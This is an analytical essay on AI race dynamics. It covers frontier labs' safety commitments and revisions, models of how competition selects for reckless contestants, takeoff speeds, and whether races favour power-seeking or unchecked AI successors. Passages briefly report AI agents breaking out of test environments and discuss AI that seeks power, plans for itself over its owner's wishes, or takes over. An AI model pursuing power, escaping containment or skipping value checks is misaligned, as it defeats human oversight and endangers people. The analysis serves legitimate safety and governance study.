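Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month later. They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Staying out of the market was the safeguard, but they still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever said late that year that the company might release something before it reaches superintelligence, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. Without a product to judge, outsiders can't tell whether the company has been more careful than the others or has just said less about its work.

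### Anthropic's promise to pause

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation and later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns no shares in the company, the power to choose a majority of its board. They finished a first version of their model Claude in 2022 but did not release it then, preferring to use it for safety research. In 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to the news site TechCrunch.

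Anthropic's best-known safeguard is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, groups of protections that Anthropic had to put in place once a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections before reaching the next level. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the revisions.

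| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests up to six months apart instead of three; signs that a model can copy itself and survive on its own now lead to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
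| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic has to disclose that it has made redactions |

The early revisions mostly loosened the policy, but not always because of rivals. Anthropic found that the three-month schedule rushed its testers, and admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, because Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard in the same month that it first had to apply Level 3. It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and much less from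 a few employees who might steal one. This may be correct, but a company that wanted to avoid missing its own standard would also have had reason to narrow it.

The February 2026 rewrite is different because Anthropic attributed it to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected the race to get worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports a statement in which the company blamed "heightened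 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new version that had less to do with rivals. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections for later levels. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard for guarding a model against theft by leading states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

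Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Third, if a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

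The promise about a clear lead resembles the leader's best strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take as many precautions as it can without falling behind. The policy therefore binds Anthropic least when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in the race models. Anthropic wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but did not promise to. If it justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies impose anyway, both its board and the Trust must approve.

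Reactions to Anthropic's revised policy depended on what people thought the old one had promised. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite defends it as the right way to reduce risk and complains that some of the old requirements distorted safety work. The employee also concedes that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

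### Does a careful entrant make the race safer?

The founders of most of these companies gave a version of Altman's 2015 argument that somebody will build the technology, so careful people should be among those who do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic looked for a middle way.

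In November, Amodei (2026) described more precisely, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, how a company at the frontier is supposed to help, through a "race to the top". A company publishes its safety methods and others adopt them. Its good practices also attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. He acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence over others' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

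Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objecting that Anthropic's example leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they make up for the racing. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

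In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when nobody's capability is known and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and three teams run a 67 percent risk. Suppose a third team enters that would run no risk if it won, but its presence still raises the other two teams' risk to 67 percent. Its entry reduces the overall risk only if it wins more than a quarter of the time. If it is twice as safe as its rivals, with a risk of 33 percent, it has to win more than half the time. But if its example brought the rivals back down to 50 percent, its entry would help even if it seldom won. The case for a careful entrant therefore depends on how far it changes its rivals' behavior, unless it is both very careful and very likely to win.

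Some employees decided that their company had failed this test. Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligence. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but dissolved it after the two men left. Leike joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon also joined Anthropic, in 2026, and left within the year. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

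### The call for pacing in September 2026

On Thursday 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that Sunday that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that people could lose control of AI if nobody acted. On the Tuesday Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not have a plan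 for aligning superintelligence.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up, without halting training. He gave two reasons for doing it now: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and AI agents at several companies had broken out of test environments, which had already led OpenAI to pause part of its work. He proposed three steps:

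1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The step on evaluators was the only one that bound Anthropic alone, and it is the only one that takes no time away from development, since evaluators can work during training.

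Dario Amodei's rivals answered within hours. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), Altman pledged to admit evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was correct, though the details were unfinished. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that America couldn't pause because China would not, and Trump dismissed the fears as the work of "very negative forces".

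On 18 September, as the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the waiver request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suit shows a difficulty with Ord's suggestion that racers could make an enforceable agreement. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and courts may not make an exception for agreements that reduce danger.

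Some practices had changed by the beginning of December. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on audits and internal controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began work with employee-like access. The team's first results show how competition limits such checks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators were free to disclose the redactions. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators can help sustain pacing,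 but this requires rivals to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see.

Anthropic also gave up some time, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. He announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the delay.

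Under the other, smaller new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the voluntary waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei replies to this general line of argument that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

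### Which channel was at work?

The clearest evidence is of companies adapting to competition. Anthropic blamed competition for the change in its scaling policy, kept much stricter standards as a recommendation for the whole industry, and promised to delay if it had a clear lead or its rivals were also being careful. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company that relaxed its standards only because of competition would also welcome rules that bound everyone, and Amodei's essays ask for such rules. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that it had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

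So far, filtering between the companies has not worked as the objection predicts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, judged in September that the company was winning the race. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution among the five, so this counts against the idea that caution always loses. It doesn't show that a company can keep an unconditional promise to pause and still lead, because Anthropic had given up that promise seven months earlier.

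Filtering within companies is easier to see. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, and Leike, Sutskever and Coxon left. Suppose half of a company's staff would support a long pause. If 20 percent of them leave each year, compared with 10 percent of the others, and new recruits resemble those who stay, supporters of a pause would make up only 36 percent of the staff after five years, even if nobody changed their mind. Recruitment can work in the other direction, and Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. But people who believe no company should be racing are unlikely to apply, and they are the most likely to insist on stopping.

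There is hardly any direct evidence for internalisation. Founders who had come to value winning for its own sake would probably still describe it as a means to safety, and might sincerely believe that. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. But a founder who believed that safety required a leading company, and that such a company needed capital, would have done the same. Delays that reduce a company's lead are better evidence of what its leaders value, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example.

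### Did the founders change?

OpenAI went from a nonprofit without investors to a company with ordinary shares. Musk went from calling for a pause to owning a company that released a leading model without a safety report. These shifts suggest that competition changed the founders' values, but much of this may have been the plan from the start. In 2015, Altman wanted to build AI before Google did. In January 2016, Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success, and Musk agreed. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's theory of change is the same as when the company began. If these founders always meant to race, competition changed their values less than their early and late statements suggest. Outsiders who relied on the early promises were still mistaken about what would happen.

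Anthropic offers a more favourable account, in which careful entrants raised everyone's standards. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, that some companies built similar filters against help with biological weapons, and that the policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators also fits this account. Legislators might have acted without Anthropic's example, but the order of events supports Anthropic's account. However, the practices that spread, namely published frameworks, filters and evaluators, require money and cause some embarrassment but take little time. An open-ended pause could make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic itself did not maintain the example it set on pausing in 2023.

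The record of five companies can't settle which account is right. Even if all five were independent and had clearly abandoned their safeguards, a true failure rate as low as 55 percent would still produce that result one time in twenty. They are not independent, since Musk co-founded two of them and former OpenAI staff founded two more. Safe Superintelligence has not clearly failed, and xAI had few safeguards to abandon. No similar companies without rivals exist for comparison, so ordinary growth and the need for capital could explain some changes that look like effects of the race. Much of the testimony comes from people with shares or reputations at stake. None of the five has won, so their record covers only how they behave while rivals are close.

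## How many rounds of selection come before one side is out of reach?

Each contest between AI companies adds a little to whatever the earlier ones selected for. Suppose that reckless contestants begin with 10 percent of the power, which makes the odds 1 to 9, and that every round of competition multiplies those odds by 1.2. After n rounds, the odds are

1.2ⁿ / 9.

Reckless contestants then hold 12 percent of the power after one round, 41 percent after ten and 81 percent after twenty. The race therefore hardly changes who is likely to rule if one side gets out of reach after one round, but changes it greatly if that takes twenty. The table gives the reckless share for weaker and stronger selection.

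| Each round multiplies the odds by | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 22% | 41% | 81% |
| 2 | 18% | 78% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 53% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

More rounds would help careful contestants just as much if the race rewarded caution. If each round divided the odds by 1.2, reckless contestants would hold only 0.3 percent of the power after twenty rounds. The formula also leaves out luck, which matters a lot when there are only five or six companies. One chance discovery could shift more power than several rounds at 1.2.

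### What counts as a round?

A round of selection is over when success or failure has changed who holds power and the contestants carry their traits into the next contest. A new generation of models counts as a round if the best one brings its maker customers, money and computing power. A funding round also counts, and a change of leadership can too, because a board chooses among candidates who may differ in caution.

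Counting these events is not enough because they vary so much in strength. Two releases a year that each multiply the odds by 1.095 have the same effect as one yearly round that multiplies them by 1.2, so extra rounds strengthen the objection only if each brings a new advantage. If six generations of models remain, as Häggström supposed, six rounds at 1.2 would raise the reckless share from 10 to 25 percent.

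AI agents could go through rounds of selection much faster than companies do. If a company replaced its least successful agents every day with altered copies of the most successful, twenty rounds would take less than three weeks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, also reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

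Selection can't act on identical copies, so the agents would have to differ in their instructions, memories or further training. Differences in instructions were enough in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where one founder's descendants could take over within 25 rounds. But selection among a company's agents changes the agents, not the directors, so it would affect who rules only if the agents made the important decisions or took power themselves.

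### Fast and slow takeoffs

In Bostrom's fast takeoff, a head start of a few months and some luck could settle the race. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In a slow takeoff, weaker but still very useful AI would spread through the economy before the strongest systems arrived, which would leave many companies and states competing with similar technology throughout.

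If luck decides a fast takeoff, the last round multiplies the odds by a number close to 1, and the winner is roughly a random draw from the leading contestants. That weakens the objection less than it seems to, because earlier rounds helped determine who leads. A company may be in front when the takeoff begins because it skipped tests for three years. A fast takeoff prevents later rounds among companies and locks in the result of the earlier ones. A takeoff that lasts only months could also include many generations of AI, if each system builds and selects its successor within days.

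A slow takeoff leaves more time for selection and for laws or agreements that change what the race rewards. If no side ever gets out of reach, selection continues indefinitely. Assadi imagines an uncoordinated civilisation spreading through space, where agents that use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more space gradually lose out.

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. In late November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further, even without more computing power. Erdil put the chance of this within the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo put it above 50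 percent, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel's view has moved towards Kokotajlo's. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

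Suppose that each round lasts a year and multiplies the odds by 1.2. Reckless contestants would then hold 12 percent of the power if the race ended in 2027 and 59 percent if it ended in 2040. These dates are only a rough guide, because automating all work and gaining a decisive strategic advantage are different events.

### Can a lead grow by itself?

Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks what would happen if AI made bigger economies grow faster, because they could turn more of their output into AI and robots that produce still more. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches, by time t, the size

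Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k sets the pace. Imagine a bloc with 60 percent of world output that neither trades with the other 40 percent nor lets them copy its technology. By the time the bloc has grown 200-fold, the others have not quite tripled their output, and the bloc accounts for 99 percent of the total. It could have reached a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody.

The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. According to Forethought, a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the US share to about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

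Copying is the most serious obstacle. A follower can imitate discoveries that took the leader years, and to prevent this a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort of this kind. A reader commenting on a forum copy of its essay, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks will become rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human will know the secrets. On that view, a head start of years would certainly be enough, and one of months might be. Christiano is less confident about security. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. A theft would start another round of selection,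 which would favor whoever is better at stealing.

A leader might also pull away without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models two rival blocs and the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, with strength ρ, and wider use supplies experience that improves the technology, with strength β. Meanwhile the follower closes the gap in technology at a rate a and the gap in use at a rate b. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

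βρ > ab.

Judging from past technologies, a might be about 0.15 a year and b about 0.17, which makes the right side 0.026. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades, but if both are 0.2, it is 0.04 and the lead grows. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so even a small head start would keep growing if the condition were met. The follower may not catch up even when hardware is scarce, because the leader can spend its extra income on more chips. Sytsma also finds that a follower achieves much more by responding while the gap is small.

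Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI. Sytsma lets each take any value between 0 and 1, and if all those values are equally likely, their product exceeds 0.026 about 88 percent of the time. The model shows how a lead could become permanent, but how often it does so in simulations depends heavily on the assumed ranges. But a short article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes two historical leads that did not last. Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both wore away as others learned to compete.

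Even a winning bloc might face more rounds. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 form a new bloc and outgrow the other 25. If bare majorities kept splitting off this way, two people would be left after seven rounds. If each round multiplied the odds that a member is reckless by 1.2, the reckless share would rise from 10 to 28 percent. The true factor might be much larger, since each split favours people who are willing to abandon their allies. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. A shared ideology could also hold the bloc together, and a country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

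### How long do leads last now?

Leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering. By late October, Astra was tied for first with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

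On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record score of 174, five points above Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within ten days OpenAI had a model that matched it, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of power. When Hong tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met the standard expected of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

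Companies outside the leading group are months behind. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap in cybersecurity, which could matter more in a struggle for power.

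The gap between countries looks much wider in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. They also report that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that pace, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American level, and the American total would probably have grown by then. A country could therefore have a lasting advantage even while its companies keep overtaking one another.

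Short leads today are poor evidence that nobody will get out of reach. Erdil described an intelligence explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is twenty times the normal speed. At that speed, a company's three-week lead would equal more than a year of ordinary progress, and its rivals might not know about it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

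### Is a short race a safe one?

If superintelligence is only a few years away, companies may have time for only a handful of rounds. Five rounds at 1.2 raise the reckless share from 10 to 22 percent, which is worrying but far from a takeover. This is a good reply to anyone who expects selection among companies to work as it does among bacteria, but it assumes that the companies start out unselected and that selection in each round is mild.

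The contestants have already been through a lot of competition. Today's states survived centuries of war and economic rivalry. The leading AI companies are young, but most of their founders and investors had succeeded in earlier contests. If those contests had already raised the reckless share to 50 percent, a single round at 1.2 would raise it to only 55, and nearly all of the danger would have existed before the race began. No one knows how large this effect is, and it may not all be harmful. Keeping promises to customers and allies also helps companies and states succeed, so past competition may have made some contestants more trustworthy.

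A single round can also be severe. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone cuts its chance of winning from a third to little more than 1 percent. That multiplies the odds against it by almost 50, as much as 21 rounds that each multiply them by 1.2. The figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but recent history makes such strong selection plausible. When a rival can match a new record within ten days, a company that stops for half a year to test its system will probably be behind when it starts again.

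This filter works only while some company is still willing to stop. If all of them have already given up long pauses to keep pace with each other, the winner will still be a company that raced, but the final round won't have eliminated a more careful one.

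## Does a race select behaviour or the goals behind it?

Suppose an altruist who wants to end disease and poverty is racing for a decisive strategic advantage against an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is a stock example of a capable agent with a pointless goal. Both need money, computing power and allies, and neither will get what it wants if the other wins. If both are patient, they will act the same way until one of them has won, and only then will their goals make a difference. A race rewards what contestants do, so it gives neither an advantage. This is the best reply to the objection's fifth step, the claim that a race selects for the winner's values as well as its tactics.

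### Why different goals call for the same strategy

The reply draws on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can infer little about a contestant's goals from its skill at winning. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions resources, information and greater intelligence as others, and observes that many of these goals are forms of power.

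Philosophers disagree about how much the second thesis can predict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI would seek power and disempower humanity. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but doubts its general usefulness, because we often can't tell which options would give an agent more power unless we know its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

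Suppose, for example, that one path leaves nine outcomes open and another leads only to a tenth. If agents' goals are chosen at random, on average 90 percent of agents will have their favourite outcome on the first path, and the other 10 percent should take the second. But if the first path leaves all ten outcomes open, an agent does at least as well by taking it, whatever its goals are.

The founder of a singleton would have something close to that kind of power. The reply to the objection also requires weaker assumptions than the argument about dangerous AI. The contestants are already seeking power, so the reply requires only that they seek it in much the same ways.

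### Compete now, spend later

The reply may hold even on a cosmic scale. Two civilisations might begin to settle an empty universe at the same time, one wanting to fill it with happy lives and the other wanting only to spread. The first could expand as fast as the second if it waited until it had reached the farthest galaxies before creating happy lives, because until then it could spend all its resources on expansion.

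Its probes would have to carry an instruction to do so, which would add very little to the data they needed anyway. If the extra weight slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, a delay of about four days at close to the speed of light. In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually decide the race. In ours, the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so the race ends long before the handicap matters.

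Paul Christiano (2019) named the general claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Whatever strategy an agent with bad values uses to gain influence, people with similar resources could use it too, and decide later what the influence is for. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. In such a game the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players have the same moves and both aim to win. Contestants for world power may differ in both the moves available to them and their goals.

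Christiano accepts several exceptions. People care about the present as well as the distant future, so they spend some of their resources on themselves, which may give a one-time advantage to an AI that cares only about the future. People might also hand their resources to an AI with bad values because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

People also cannot copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. An AI that obeyed its owner's mistaken wishes would lose to one that made better plans for itself. Christiano answers that owners need not understand the plan, because they could ask their AI to gain influence for them and make sure they stay in control of it. This requires an AI that is as capable as its rivals and actually works for its owner, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee.

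### When good values get in the way

Copying also fails when an agent's values forbid the strategy itself. A contestant who refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one who will do anything. Suppose two contestants are equally able but only one is willing to lie, and in a fifth of their contests lying raises the liar's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The liar then wins 54 percent of all contests and the honest contestant 46 percent, so each contest multiplies the odds in the liar's favour by about 1.17. Over twenty contests, that would turn even odds into odds of about 25 to 1. The calculation assumes that nobody punishes the liar.

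Some strategies do harm along the way. If a contestant could grow fastest by running billions of suffering digital workers, an altruist would count their suffering as a loss, while the paperclip maximiser would not. Likewise, the altruist may reject a plan that endangers humanity but not the AI itself, while the maximiser would lose nothing by it.

Altruists usually have people to protect, and a rival can extract concessions by threatening those people, who need food, medicine and a habitable planet. An AI that cares only about paperclips is harder to threaten this way because it can keep copies of itself wherever it likes.

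Reflection also takes time. A contestant who wonders whether a plan is wrong may spend months deciding and then reject it, while a less thoughtful rival carries it out. The plan may even be a mistake by the rival's own standards. In that case the race favours contestants who do not examine their values, whatever those values are.

These handicaps put good contestants at a disadvantage to bad ones only if the bad ones lack them. A nationalist dictator has a population to protect, and a religious movement with terrible aims may have strict rules against lying. A real race may not include a rival with no scruples and nothing to defend.

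### Values that want growth for its own sake

Writers on the far future call an agent's values locust-like if it wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no further use for what it takes. Suppose a colonist could reach the next galaxy slightly sooner by burning up the whole of the one it is in. The altruist would refuse, because it was racing for the galaxy's resources, and so would the paperclip maximiser, which needs the matter for paperclips. The locust-like agent would burn the galaxy and get ahead of both.

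In most of the race models, all the contestants would be better off if they slowed down together, so an enforceable agreement would solve the problem. The altruist and the paperclip maximiser could make such an agreement not to burn galaxies. Neither could make one with the locust-like agent, because it loses nothing it values when it wastes resources. The others would have to stop it from arising or growing strong, which could require a frightening degree of control over everyone.

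How large the advantage would be depends on unknown facts about technology. If settlers can defend a galaxy with a small part of its resources, arriving second is of little use, however fast the latecomer grows. Wasting resources also gains settlers less as unclaimed space runs out. AI companies racing over the next few years will not have galaxies of resources to waste.

Milder versions of these values could matter sooner. A company whose leaders enjoy growth for its own sake will reinvest profits that others would pay out or give away. It gains a little from this in each round, even if its leaders also care about other things.

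### Who checks the successors?

An agent that expands has to create successors, such as copies, improved versions, colonies or new managers. If it wants them to share its values, it has to check them, and an agent that doesn't care can skip the checks. Suppose a careless agent's resources double every generation, while checks slow a careful agent's growth by 5 percent. After twenty generations the careless line has doubled twenty times and the careful line only nineteen, so the careless line holds two thirds of their combined resources.

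The founder of the careless line may not benefit from this. If 5 percent of its successors lose the original values in each generation, only 36 percent of the line still holds them at the end. Together, those successors have about 72 percent as much power as the careful line. An agent that wants its values to prevail should therefore run the checks, but agents that don't care what their successors value will still tend to take over.

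This effect nearly disappears if checking barely slows growth. If it slowed growth by 0.1 percent instead of 5, the careless line would be only about 1.4 percent larger after twenty generations. An advanced AI would have vast computing power to spend on checks, and good reason to do so, since a hostile successor could do it great harm. But more capable successors may also be harder to check, so checking might continue to slow growth substantially. It does so at present because developers change their designs quickly and have no reliable way to verify a model's values. Over the next few years, then, skipping checks may give contestants a larger advantage than locust-like values would.

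### Can competition change a contestant's own values?

In all these cases the race selects among contestants whose values stay the same. Internalisation would change a contestant's values. A rational agent has a reason to resist that because, as Bostrom points out, it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future.

Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent might change its goals on purpose, and two of them could easily arise in a race. First, if others can observe an agent's goals, it may get better deals by adopting different ones. For example, partners would trust it more if they could confirm that it valued keeping promises as an end in itself. Second, an agent might drop part of its goals if storing and processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Competition could therefore make an agent more honest in some respects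 and simplify its goals.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that human kindness came from competition. People who formed groups could defeat people who fought alone, and anger at cheats helped hold the groups together. Nobody has time to calculate in every case whether stealing would benefit them, so societies turned the usual answer into a simple rule and taught it to their children as a value. This process, called internalisation, produced some of the values that a singleton ought to protect.

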